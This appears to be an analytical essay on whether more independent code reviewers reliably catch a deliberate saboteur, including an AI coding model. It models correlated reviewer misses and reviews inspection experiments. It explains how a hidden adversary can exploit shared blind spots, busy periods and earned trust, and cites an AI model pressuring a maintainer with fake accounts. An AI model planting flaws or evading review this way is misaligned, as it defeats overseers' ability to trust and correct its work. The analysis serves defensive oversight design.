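# Does adding more independent reviewers reliably catch a capable hidden adversary?

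## What does the many-eyes claim say, and what is a hidden adversary?

The many-eyes hypothesis is the claim that, with enough people examining a program, every flaw in it will be obvious to someone. It comes from open-source software, whose developers publish their source code (the human-readable text of a program) so that anyone can read, change and reuse it. The American programmer Eric Raymond stated the idea in 1997 and named it Linus's law, after Linus Torvalds, who started the Linux operating system. Open-source developers have since used it to argue that public code is safer than secret code. The claim also bears on AI, since companies whose models write much of their software still rely on human reviewers to find faults in it.

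Raymond's original claim was narrower than the one people usually attribute to him, and it had nothing to do with sabotage.

### A claim about debugging

Raymond (1997), in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, contrasted two ways of building software. In the "cathedral", a small group works in private and rarely releases a new version, waiting until it believes it has removed the bugs. In the "bazaar", developers release constantly, bugs included, and let users help. Torvalds had built Linux this way, sometimes releasing more than one version a day, and Raymond tried the method on his own email program, fetchmail.

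Raymond states the law in two forms in his chapter *Release Early, Release Often*. The slogan is "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". The longer, more careful statement is that if a project has enough beta-testers and co-developers, they will soon pin down "almost every problem", and somebody will find the fix obvious. (Beta-testers are users who try out unfinished versions.) The slogan replaces "almost every problem" with "all bugs", and people who run the program with people who look at it.

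Torvalds objected to an earlier wording, which said that every problem would be transparent to somebody. He said that the person who finds a problem is often not the person who understands it, and that finding it is the bigger challenge. Raymond accepted the correction.

He attributed the method's success to variety among the people involved. Each new user stresses the program in a different way, and each co-developer brings slightly different tools and habits. A larger crowd is therefore more likely to include someone who finds a given bug easy, even though it is as hard as before for everyone else. He also thought the work divides well. People hunting bugs have to talk to a coordinating developer but hardly at all to one another, so the project avoids the usual problem with bigger teams, in which the number of pairs who must keep in touch grows with the square of the headcount.

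Raymond offered Linux as evidence. He argued that if the law were false, a system that complex, with that many people working on it, should have collapsed under its undiscovered bugs, but it ran for months or years without a restart. This is decent evidence about bugs that crash a system, but weak evidence about vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let someone make a program do what its owner forbids. A program with a vulnerability can run perfectly well until an attacker exploits it.

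A writer on Microsoft's security blog later pointed out that the longer statement has little to do with reading code. It depends on having many testers and enough developers, which a closed-source company can also have. More than a million people, for example, used the test version of one Windows XP update. Microsoft had an obvious interest in making this argument, but its reading of Raymond's text is correct.

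### The extension to back doors

Raymond soon extended the idea to security. In *Eric Raymond -- Interview by Michael Nadeau* (1999), he compared open source with cryptography, where specialists had long refused to trust an algorithm that outsiders could not examine. In *Microsoft -- Designed for Insecurity* (2000), he applied the argument to back doors, which are hidden ways into a program that bypass its normal controls. News services had reported that Microsoft programmers had put one into the company's FrontPage web server software. Raymond wrote that Apache, an open-source web server, would never have one, because back doors "stand out like a sore thumb in source code" and many of Apache's tens of thousands of webmasters look over the changes in each new release. He argued that a back door would be unlikely to last four days, and that anyone competent enough to plant one would know this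 and not bother.

Two days later, in *Designed for Insecurity -- reprised* (2000), Raymond told readers that one of the discoverers had retracted his report about FrontPage and that the cause might have been a badly configured server, but he kept his general point. He added in another email to news organisations that nobody had ever tried to put a back door in Apache because the community would trace it to its author.

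This claim is much stronger than the one about debugging, and there is less evidence for it. Nobody knew of a back door in Apache, which is consistent with Raymond's account but also with somebody having planted one that went unnoticed.

Landwehr, Bull and colleagues at the US Naval Research Laboratory had already given a reason to doubt the extension in *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples* (1994), which sorted 50 documented security flaws by how each got into its program. They reasoned that if most flaws are accidental, spending more on code review and testing may work reasonably well. If the important ones are malicious, those measures "are much less likely to help", and it may be better to hire more trustworthy programmers or pay experts to attack the system. They based this on reasoning rather than measurement, and they warned that their 50 cases were not a representative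 sample.

Their distinction between accidental and planted flaws matters most for the many-eyes hypothesis. An accidental flaw is a vulnerability that nobody intended, while a planted flaw is a vulnerability or back door that somebody put in on purpose and made to look harmless. Some cases are awkward, such as a feature for remote repairs that also lets intruders in. That weakness counts as accidental because the programmer meant to add only the feature.

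### How code gets into a project

Anyone can propose a change to most open-source projects, but only a maintainer has the authority to accept it. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes the usual process on GitHub, which hosts many of these projects. The contributor makes a separate copy or branch of the code, edits it, and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the edits into the main version. Reviewers comment on the changed lines, and automated tests and scanners run. The contributor revises the code, and someone merges the change once the required reviews and checks are complete. Users eventually receive it in a release.

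Linux uses mailing lists and has more layers of review. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *How the development process works*, a contributor posts a change to the relevant list for early comments. The maintainer of that part of the system may then accept it, which exposes it to wider review alongside other people's work but does not guarantee it a place in the main version. The documentation calls this description somewhat idealised and notes that most maintainers have day jobs.

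Eyes can therefore fall on a piece of code at three moments, and the people looking have quite different things in front of them:

- Before acceptance, a few reviewers read the proposed change. They know who wrote it and can refuse it, but they may see little beyond the changed lines.
- After release, anybody in the world can read the whole program. Nobody has to.
- When something goes wrong in use, a user or administrator notices a crash, a slowdown or a break-in and works backwards to the cause.

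Raymond's debugging argument relies mostly on people who run into problems while using the software. His Apache argument depends on webmasters who read each new release. In both, he says little about the few reviewers who see a change before it is merged, and only they can stop a planted flaw from reaching users.

### Looking, recognising, being in time, and finding the author

The phrase "enough eyeballs" conflates four questions: whether anyone looks at the code, whether that person can recognise the flaw, whether they discover it before the harm occurs, and whether anyone works out who was responsible.

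Schneier (2020), in *Open Source Does Not Equal Secure*, points out that publishing code makes it available for evaluation but does not mean anyone has evaluated it. John Viega, who wrote the mailing-list program Mailman, gives an example from his own work in Datamation's *The Myth of Open Source Security*. For three years, until March 2000, Mailman contained several glaring security holes that he had written before he knew much about security. People installed the program thousands of times, but nobody reported the holes, and Viega found them himself. He attributes this to every user assuming that somebody else had checked the code, an assumption that gets easier to make as a program becomes more popular.

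People who read the code may not recognize its security flaws. Viega observed that people mostly read source code because they want to change something, so they look at the part they want to change and think about their new feature. Expertise helps, but it isn't always enough. He cites wu-ftpd, a file-transfer server of fewer than 8,000 lines that hackers and professional auditors had examined many times. An automated tool flagged one spot in it as possibly exploitable. Researchers studied the flagged code for a couple of days and decided that no attack was possible, but more than a year later an expert audit proved them wrong.

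A separate problem is that a flaw may be found too late. SecurityFocus' *Wide Open Source* objected to enthusiasts' claims on the grounds that attackers, not peer reviewers, discovered many of the holes in open-source programs. Defenders sometimes learn of a flaw only when they find an intruder's tools on a compromised machine. The many-eyes claim still holds in such a case, because someone found the bug, but the discovery came too late to protect the machine's owner.

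Accidental and planted flaws differ most in how much it matters who introduced them. It hardly matters who made an honest mistake, since repairing the code solves the problem. But if reviewers repair a planted flaw as though it were a mistake, the culprit remains free to try again. If reviewers catch nine in ten planted flaws but treat each as a mistake, and the attempts are independent, someone who tries ten times has about a 65% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

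Specialists have disagreed about how easy it is to tell planted flaws from accidental ones. Landwehr and colleagues thought it should be possible in practice, since hardly anybody writes a Trojan horse (a harmful program posing as a useful one) by accident. Viega was less sure. Enthusiasts liked to cite a Trojan horse in TCP wrappers that people found quickly in early 1999, but he pointed out that its code was glaringly out of place. Well-made Trojan horses generally look like ordinary bugs. He asked how anyone could know that one of the old wu-ftpd flaws was not planted deliberately. For such flaws, Raymond's confidence that the community would trace the author seems misplaced, because the history of the code can show who wrote a line without showing why.

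### The capable hidden adversary

Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, distinguishes reliable programs from secure ones. A reliable program has to work on "Murphy's computer", where random errors and mistakes occur. Raymond's law is about this kind of failure. A secure program has to work on what Ross Anderson and Roger Needham called "Satan's computer", where an intelligent opponent inside the system keeps trying new ways to make it fail at the worst possible moment.

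A hidden adversary is a trusted contributor, human or AI, who secretly works against the project and adapts to its reviewers. Such a contributor commits sabotage, which is deliberate harm to work they were entrusted with. The definition excludes outsiders who break in and insiders who are merely careless. For an AI system, it depends on conduct, so applying it doesn't require settling whether a model has motives in the human sense.

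A hidden adversary has watched maintainers accept and reject changes, and has some idea of which checks run and what reviewers tend to care about. An honest programmer may know all this too, but does not use it to get flaws past review.

Accidental flaws can occur anywhere, including in parts of a project that many people read. A hidden adversary chooses where and when to act, so it can wait for a busy week or pick a part that few people read. The total number of people who look at the project then matters much less than the number who look at that part at that time.

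A hidden adversary can influence the reviewers. It can earn their trust with months of good work, or become a maintainer itself, as the contributor behind the XZ Utils backdoor of 2024 did. It can also pressure them, as an Anthropic model did in a 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute when it used fake accounts against a project's maintainer. Raymond's debuggers did not face this problem, because bugs cannot influence the people looking for them.

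### What "reliably" has to mean

Let p(f) be the chance that a project's whole review process finds a flaw f before the flaw does harm. For accidental flaws, the useful measure is the average of p(f), weighted by how often people make each kind of mistake. An adversary can choose which flaw to introduce, so if it knows the process perfectly, the useful measure is the lowest p(f) among the flaws that would serve its purpose.

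The catch rates for accidental and planted flaws can be far apart. If there are ten equally common kinds of flaw, and reviewers catch nine of them 99% of the time and the tenth 10% of the time, they will catch about 90% of accidental flaws. But they will catch only 10% of the flaws planted by an adversary who knows which kind they usually miss. Real adversaries know less and will sometimes choose badly, so the catch rate for their flaws should fall between these two figures, though a high catch rate for ordinary bugs is little help in estimating where.

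Reliable detection therefore means a high chance of finding the flaws an adversary would choose, rather than the average flaw, before they do harm. Review can be worth having without meeting this demanding standard. A modest risk of exposure may deter someone with a career to lose, and this part of Raymond's Apache argument is sound. But such deterrence depends on reviewers identifying the culprit as well as the flaw, and on the culprit caring about the consequences.

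### Why the question arises for AI

Models now write much of the code at leading AI laboratories, and people are supposed to check it. Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025, according to State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents*. Clinton, in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, calls Claude the "primary creator and reviewer", with human engineers owning final approval. It is less clear how much that approval involves. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the team's statement that nobody keeps a complete mental model of Claude Code, a programming tool that Claude itself mostly writes. Customers have told Anthropic that many pull requests are skimmed rather than read closely, according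 to the company's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*. Other organisations are short of reviewers' attention too. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and managers, funded by a vendor of AI review tools. In it, 45% named review capacity as their biggest bottleneck, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as well as human ones. The survey also found that 47% said their organisations have AI agents review the code those agents wrote, in which case a hidden adversary would be one of its own reviewers.

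## How much should each extra reviewer add in theory?

If reviewers miss flaws independently of one another, it is easy to calculate what an extra one adds. Suppose each reviewer has a chance p of finding a given flaw in one review (the detection probability). One reviewer misses it with probability 1 − p, all n of them miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance that at least one finds it is therefore

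1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.3, one reviewer catches 30% of flaws, three catch 66%, five catch 83% and ten catch 97%. Each later reviewer adds less because they only help with flaws that everyone before them missed. The second reviewer adds 21 percentage points and the tenth adds about one. Still, on this arithmetic a project can make up for mediocre reviewers by having enough of them, which is roughly the many-eyes hypothesis.

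### Flaws that are hard for everybody

The formula uses the same p for every flaw, but some flaws are much harder to see than others.

The standard treatment comes from work on safety-critical software. Engineers sometimes have several teams write the same program separately, then run all the versions at once and act on the majority's output, a technique called N-version programming. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) modeled how often such versions would fail together, measuring an input's difficulty by the share of programmers whose version would get it wrong. If difficulty varies between inputs, versions fail together more often than independence predicts, even if the programmers never communicate. When one version fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the other versions are more likely to fail too. Failures are independent only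 if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, showed that the same mathematics applies to people looking for faults in a single program. Let m be the chance that one reviewer misses a particular flaw. Two reviewers who work separately both miss it with probability m². Averaging over all flaws gives

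average of m² = (average of m)² + variance of m

Someone who assumes independence uses only the first term on the right. Because the variance can't be negative, they never overestimate the chance that both reviewers miss a flaw, and they underestimate it whenever flaws differ in difficulty.

For example, suppose p is 0.5 for half of all flaws and 0.02 for the other half, so the average p is 0.26. The table compares what the simple formula predicts from that average with what the reviewers would actually catch.

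| Reviewers | Prediction from average p | Actual average | Hard half only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 26% | 2% |
| 3 | 59% | 47% | 6% |
| 10 | 95% | 59% | 18% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 82% | 64% |
| 149 | over 99.9% | 98% | 95% |

Ten reviewers catch practically all the easy flaws but few of the hard ones. A flaw that all ten miss is almost certainly hard, so an eleventh reviewer has about a 2% chance of finding it. A project that correctly measured its reviewers' average performance and put it into the simple formula would expect the ten to miss one flaw in twenty, but they would actually miss two in five.

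The last column applies to a hidden adversary who knows which flaws are hard to catch. Ten reviewers would catch 18% of the flaws it plants, and catching 95% would take 149. Returns barely diminish, from 2 percentage points for the first reviewer to 1.7 for the tenth, but they are low from the start.

Eckhardt and Lee's illustration with voting programs shows a similar gap. They asked how many versions, each failing on about one input in 5,000, it would take to get the system's failure rate below one in a billion. The answer was five if the versions failed independently, but seventeen under a distribution of difficulty that they considered reasonable. They chose that distribution by judgment because nobody had measured one, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

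A shared blind spot, a kind of flaw that reviewers tend to miss together, is the extreme case. If all reviewers always miss the same 20% of flaws, no number of them can catch more than 80%. If each reviewer has a 30% chance of catching each remaining flaw, ten reviewers catch about 78% of all flaws, and another ninety add only about two points. Ordinary review records won't reveal this limit, because they don't include flaws that nobody found.

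### Evidence that separate people fail together

All this matters only if people who work separately make related mistakes. In the best-known test, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with one another, and accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran every program on a million more tests and compared its output with that of a heavily tested reference program.

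Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the tests. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been about 127 such tests, according to the calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two tests, eight programs failed.

Shared teaching at one university does not seem to explain the common faults, since all those that Knight and Leveson had analysed involved programs from both universities. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not on a computer with limited precision. More than one student overlooked one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a line. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer in the group shared several faults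 with other programs.

About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson offered a few possible reasons. Some parts of a problem may be harder, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Compilers and tests may also remove the faults peculiar to one person and leave the common misconceptions behind. If something similar happens in code review, the flaws that survive several reviewers will disproportionately be ones the next reviewer is also likely to miss.

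Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result might not extend to other programs. The programmers were students, and the programs were only 327 to 1,004 lines long. Some advocates of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their critics had described it inaccurately. The basic finding has held up since. When Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI-written programs in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, they counted 429 joint failures, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

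This result applies only partly to reviewers, because writing a program is a different task from looking for faults in one. It does show that keeping people apart is not enough to make their errors independent, but it doesn't show that extra people are useless. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that when Knight and Leveson combined their programs into voting trios, the trios were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some trios were worse than some single programs. That average improvement is well worth having, but it doesn't support a strong claim about any particular trio.

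It is also hard to show that a particular group is as good as multiplication suggests. If two reviewers each miss one flaw in 1,000, independence implies that together they miss one in a million, which nobody could realistically check. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption for software that has to be this reliable. Even to be 99% confident that a group misses no more than one flaw in 1,000, an overseer would have to test it on about 4,600 flaws and see it find every one. The result would apply only to flaws like the ones in the test.

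### Reviewers who find different things hard

So far every reviewer has found the same flaws hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods, and so may struggle with different things. For reviewers of two kinds, A and B, the average chance that both miss a flaw becomes

average of (m_A × m_B) = (average of m_A) × (average of m_B) + covariance of m_A and m_B

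The covariance is positive if the same flaws tend to be hard for both A and B. It is negative if flaws that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, and the pair then does better than independence predicts.

Littlewood and colleagues had data from an experiment on railway signalling software in which this happened. Psychologists trained some computer science students to check code by reading it and others to test it by running it. They gave both groups two programs containing sixteen faults in all, of kinds that real signalling engineers had made. This was a seeded test, meaning the overseers inserted known faults to measure how often people catch them. After exclusions, the psychologists had results for 27 checkers and 36 testers.

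Checkers missed 43% of the faults on average and testers missed 48%, but they often missed different ones. For example, testers missed one fault 94% of the time, while checkers missed it only 15% of the time. From these rates, Littlewood and colleagues calculated that a pair of checkers would miss 24% of faults, a pair of testers 31%, and a mixed pair 19%. If checkers and testers missed faults independently, the mixed pair would miss 21%.

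An improvement from 24% to 19% is useful but not dramatic. The advantage would be larger against an adversary that knew these miss rates and could choose whichever of the sixteen faults was best for it. Its fault would get past two checkers 66% of the time and two testers 89% of the time, but one of each only 41% of the time. Fewer faults are hard for both members of the mixed pair, and those are the faults an adversary would want. The exact figures don't deserve much weight because they come from only sixteen faults and a few dozen students.

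In the earlier example, ten reviewers with a 2% chance each catch 18% of the hard flaws. Adding an eleventh who has a 30% chance on those flaws raises this to 43%, an improvement that would otherwise take about eighteen more reviewers like the original ten. If the original reviewers all have a blind spot that the newcomer doesn't, adding more reviewers like them wouldn't help at all with the flaws in it.

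Littlewood and colleagues also proved that, if several methods are equally good and there is no reason to prefer one combination over another, it is best to spread effort across them as evenly as possible. When the methods are not equally good, a second copy of a better reviewer may be a better choice than a bad reviewer that is very different from the others.

### One flag or a majority?

The calculations above count a flaw as caught if at least one reviewer finds it. Groups often decide by majority vote instead, and a famous argument supports this. The *Jury Theorems* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces it to the French mathematician Condorcet, who proved the first such theorem in 1785. The theorem applies to a group choosing between two options, such as guilty and innocent. If the members judge independently and each has the same probability of being right, above one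 half, then the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows.

Reviewers looking for subtle flaws will often fail the accuracy condition, and adding more of them then makes a majority vote less likely to catch the flaw. If each has a 30% chance of flagging a sabotaged change, a majority vote of three reviewers will flag it 22% of the time, five will flag it 16% of the time, and eleven only 8%. Eckhardt and Lee found the same effect in their voting programs, where extra versions do harm on any input that most versions get wrong. In one of their constructed examples, seven versions were best and adding more made the system worse.

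The remedy is to require fewer flags. Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues noted in *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* (2019) that Condorcet's theorem treats all errors alike, although there are two kinds. An animal can flee from a predator that isn't there, or fail to flee from one that is. The best quorum, the share of the group that must raise the alarm before the group acts, lies between the members' false-alarm rate and their detection rate. If reviewers flag 30% of sabotaged changes and 5% of honest ones, a large group can tell the two apart with any quorum between 5% and 30%, which is far below a simple majority.

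This still requires independence. Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems* argues that the premises of independence and competence pull against each other. Varying difficulty is one way to see why. Reviewers may well err independently on one particular flaw, but they may not be good at finding it. They may be good on average across all flaws, but then their errors are no longer independent. The paper concludes that the claim that huge groups are infallible rests on unjustified premises, while the more modest claim that larger groups are more reliable does not. That seems about right for reviewers too, provided the group combines their opinions sensibly.

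### What the false alarms cost

Letting any one reviewer raise the alarm gives the best chance of catching sabotage, but it also raises the number of false alarms. If ten reviewers each wrongly flag 5% of honest changes, independently of one another, about 40% of honest changes will get at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

Sabotage is presumably rare, which makes this much worse. Suppose that 100 out of a million changes are sabotaged, and that each reviewer flags a sabotaged change 30% of the time. The table shows the results for ten reviewers under different rules.

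| Flags needed | Sabotaged changes flagged, out of 100 | Honest changes flagged, out of 999,900 | False alarms per real case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | about 401,000 | about 4,100 |
| 2 | 85 | about 86,000 | about 1,000 |
| 3 | 62 | about 11,500 | about 190 |
| 6 (a majority) | 5 | about 3 | fewer than 1 |

Under the one-flag rule, almost every flag is false. If each flagged change took half an hour to investigate, finding one sabotaged change would take about 2,000 hours, or roughly a year of one person's work. Requiring two flags cuts the false alarms by almost four fifths and loses only 12 of the 97 real cases, which looks like an excellent tradeoff.

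Requiring two reviewers to agree works poorly for the flaws that matter most, because the group loses nearly all of its chance of detecting them. If each of ten independent reviewers has a 2% chance of finding a hard flaw, there is an 18% chance that at least one finds it but only a 1.6% chance that at least two do. Counting flags without looking at the reasons for them doesn't help either. A reviewer who finds the hard flaw 2% of the time, and otherwise raises a false alarm 5% of the time, will flag the sabotaged change about 7% of the time and an honest one 5% of the time. Telling those two rates apart with a 5% chance of error each way would take well over a thousand independent reviewers.

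The case for the one-flag rule is that a reviewer's finding, unlike a vote, can be checked. The reviewer can point to the line and explain what is wrong, so one person with a working demonstration should outweigh nine who saw nothing. Investigating a false alarm about sabotage may also turn up an ordinary bug. The number of false alarms a project can tolerate therefore depends mostly on how easily and accurately it can check them. Checks can fail too, as they did with wu-ftpd. If investigators dismiss half of the real flags, ten reviewers who would have caught 18% of hard flaws catch only 9%.

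### An adversary who has to act repeatedly

The low chances of catching a hard flaw apply to a single attempt. An adversary who needs to act many times risks detection each time, so its chance of being caught at least once grows with the number of attempts.

If ten reviewers each have an independent 2% chance of catching a hard flaw, at least one of them will catch it about 18% of the time. If an adversary plants ten such flaws and the chances are also independent across flaws, the reviewers will catch at least one about 87% of the time, the same as with 100 reviews at 2% each (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). When the adversary repeats the attack, the defenders benefit as much as they would from multiplying the number of reviewers, without needing more reviews per change.

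The argument is strongest when the adversary needs several changes in place to achieve anything. If reviewers have an 18% chance of catching each hard flaw, a plan that needs three and fails if any is caught gets through only 55% of the time. The argument also works well against an adversary who wants to do lasting damage by degrading a project's work a little at a time. But many adversaries need only one success, and a single back door in widely used software may be enough. At the same 18% chance, an adversary that continues until it is first caught gets four or five flaws through on average.

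The 87% chance of catching at least one of the ten flaws matters most if the reviewers recognise what they caught as sabotage, because they can then recheck everything the same person or model has submitted and may find the earlier flaws too. Otherwise, they will fix only what they caught, which may be just one flaw.

Finally, attempts by the same adversary are unlikely to be independent, just as reviewers are not, because an adversary who has found a blind spot can keep using it. Suppose that half of all adversaries have found a kind of flaw that the reviewers always miss, and that the reviewers catch 37% of attempts by the other half. The average is still about 18% per attempt. But over ten attempts, the reviewers will catch nearly all of the adversaries who haven't found the flaw and none of those who have. The chance of catching a given adversary is therefore just under 50%, rather than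 the 87% expected if attempts were independent, and further attempts barely increase it.

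## What happens in experiments when several people review the same code?

Researchers can test how much extra reviewers help by giving many people the same code with known flaws. In the main experiments on vulnerabilities, people worked alone, but researchers can pool the participants' results afterwards to calculate how often a group of a given size would have included someone who found the flaw.

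### One reviewer and one flaw

In one experiment, researchers hired 30 developers to look for vulnerabilities in a small web application by reading its code. The application had seven known vulnerabilities of three common types, and nobody found all seven. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more that didn't exist, so their success may partly reflect a greater willingness to report code as vulnerable rather than greater skill.

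Whether a reviewer catches a flaw depends heavily on what the flaw is. For *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) recruited 146 people online, most of them software developers, and asked each to review about 140 lines of code that failed to check user input properly. The instructions did not mention security. 80 participants received a version vulnerable to SQL injection, an attack commonly covered in textbooks, in which an attacker types text that the program passes to its database as part of a command. The other 66 received a version that failed to reject a negative number, which let users benefit in an unintended way.

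The two flaws have the same root cause and similar fixes, but 52 of the 80 participants (65%) found the SQL injection, while only 14 of the 66 (21%) found the unchecked number.

The simple formula for independent reviewers works here because the participants worked separately and the calculation treats one flaw at a time. Three participants picked at random would have a 96% chance of including someone who found the SQL injection, but only a 51% chance of including someone who found the unchecked number. Raising that 51% to 95% would take thirteen participants.

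### Telling reviewers what to look for

After the first review, Braz and colleagues told the participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let those who had missed it look again. This time, 13 of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection found it, but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the unchecked number did. The other 60 never found the vulnerability in their code.

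Participants had missed the SQL injection largely because, although they knew about the flaw, they were busy checking whether the code worked and followed good practice. Telling them to look for a vulnerability helped less with the unchecked number. The researchers had also put an ordinary bug into the code to see whether participants were taking the task seriously, and eight of those who missed the unchecked number said they had mistaken this bug for the vulnerability. Telling people that code contains a vulnerability can apparently lead them to stop at the first problem they find.

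A year later the group ran a controlled experiment on the effect of instructions, *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022). It gave 150 participants 160 lines of code for registering users of a web service. The code had two vulnerabilities. It could write a user's unencrypted password to an error log, and it protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break quickly. The control group of 33 participants received no special instruction. Another 41 read that the researchers were interested in security problems, and read a definition of a vulnerability. The remaining 76 read the same text and received a security checklist.

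Of the 33 participants who did not receive the instruction, one (3%) noticed the password in the log and seven (21%) noticed MD5. Of the 117 who received it, with or without a checklist, 46% noticed the password and 62% noticed MD5.

Braz and colleagues found that a couple of sentences asking reviewers to focus on security raised the probability of detection from 12% to 54%, taking both vulnerabilities together. That is a very large effect, about four and a half times. In their abstract they write that the probability rose eight times, but their results section shows that this figure is an odds ratio. The odds are the chance of finding a flaw divided by the chance of missing it.

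The checklists didn't help significantly. One had 22 items, and the other had only seven, all relevant to this code, including items that pointed to the two vulnerabilities. Some participants had spotted the flaws before they consulted the list, and others didn't know enough to use it. One person who missed the MD5 vulnerability had considered MD5 and decided it was a good choice.

The raw counts from the two experiments show how many independent reviewers like the participants a project would need to have a 95% chance that at least one finds a given flaw.

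| Flaw | Told to look for security problems? | Share who found it | Reviewers needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | No | 65% | 3 |
| Unchecked number | No | 21% | 13 |
| MD5 | No | 21% | 13 |
| MD5 | Yes | 62% | 4 |
| Password in log | No | 3% | 98 |
| Password in log | Yes | 46% | 5 |

One reviewer with the instruction was about as effective as four without it for MD5, and about as effective as twenty for the password in the log. The figure of 98 rests on a single participant, so the true number could easily be 20 or several hundred. But for both flaws the instruction helped more than a second or third reviewer would have, and it costs almost nothing. According to Braz and colleagues, the researchers who hired the 30 developers were concerned about cost and warned that manual review could be impractical if it takes several people to find one vulnerability.

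There are two reasons not to expect too much from instructions. The 2022 experiment measured only whether people found the two vulnerabilities, so it doesn't show how many extra false alarms the instruction produced. An instruction also mostly helps people who would recognise the flaw if they were looking for it. It will help much less when reviewers share a blind spot, as the seven out of 52 suggest.

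### Do larger teams find more?

Other researchers have studied teams directly, mostly using ordinary defects rather than vulnerabilities. *The Optimal Team Size for UML Design Inspections* (Boodoo, El Emam and colleagues, 2000) describes an earlier experiment in which 27 graduate students worked in nine teams of three. The average team found 35% of the defects, and all nine teams combined found 78%.

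Pooling the teams' results more than doubled the share of defects found, which supports a modest form of the many-eyes hypothesis. But if the defects had all been equally hard to find, nine independent teams that each found 35% of them would together have found about 98%. The actual nine found 78%, about as many as three or four such teams would have. Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts this pattern when some defects are much harder to find than others.

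Boodoo and colleagues had 16 professional designers separately inspect the same design document, a set of diagrams of a planned program. They then combined the designers' lists of defects to form imaginary teams of every size from two to fifteen, and counted how many different defects each team had. The number rose with every added designer, but by less each time.

Boodoo and colleagues point out that larger teams were bound to find more defects on average, since each added reviewer has some chance of finding one that the others missed. They asked when the extra defects are worth the extra work, and concluded that the best team size depends mainly on how expensive it is to find a defect later. Even under modest assumptions about that expense, teams of two were far too small. The same reasoning would justify large teams against sabotage, where a miss may be extremely harmful, provided that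 the extra reviewers have a reasonable chance of finding what the others missed.

However, real teams may not do as well as combined lists. Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, followed 88 inspections of new code over 18 months as developers at the telephone equipment company Lucent Technologies wrote a compiler. Each inspection covered about 300 lines on average. For each one, the researchers randomly chose the number of teams (one or two) and the number of reviewers per team (one, two or four). Most reviewers came from a pool of 11 professionals who had been with the organisation for at least five years. They first read the code alone, then met as a team with its author.

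Single reviewers did worse than pairs, but teams of four found no more defects than pairs did and used significantly more working time. This is puzzling, because four reviewers should have found about twice as many defects as two. Members of the larger teams individually found as many defects as members of pairs, and in a typical inspection no defect appeared on more than one person's list.

Porter and colleagues suggest that the larger teams lost their advantage at the meetings, where they rejected a higher share of the issues that members raised, possibly including real defects. That may be part of the explanation, but it doesn't account for another result. When two pairs inspected the same code in separate meetings, their findings barely overlapped, yet together they found no more than a single pair typically found in other code. Either each pair did less well when another pair was also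 at work, or the experiment was too noisy to show a real improvement. Noise probably played a large part, because inspections found only about 12 defects per thousand lines, or three or four in a typical piece of code, and just 13 of the 88 inspections used a team of four.

Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) reanalysed the same inspections in *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections*, accounting for differences in the reviewers and the code. Team size made no significant difference (p = 0.6, meaning that chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 60% of the time). The code's length, its purpose and the presence of either of two particular reviewers all mattered a great deal. One of those two was never the sole reviewer of a piece of code, so the poor record of lone reviewers may partly reflect who they were.

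Third and fourth reviewers may still provide a moderate benefit, since the data are too noisy to rule one out. But any benefit was small compared with the differences between pieces of code and between people. A project that wants to catch more defects may do better by identifying its best reviewers than by adding average ones.

Years of professional software development are a poor guide to which reviewers will find vulnerabilities. They did not predict this in either experiment by Braz and colleagues, once the researchers allowed for other factors. A habit of thinking about vulnerabilities while writing code did predict it in the 2021 experiment, and in the 2022 experiment for the password in the log. Participants reported this habit themselves, so a test with seeded vulnerabilities would be a better guide.

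### What a meeting adds and removes

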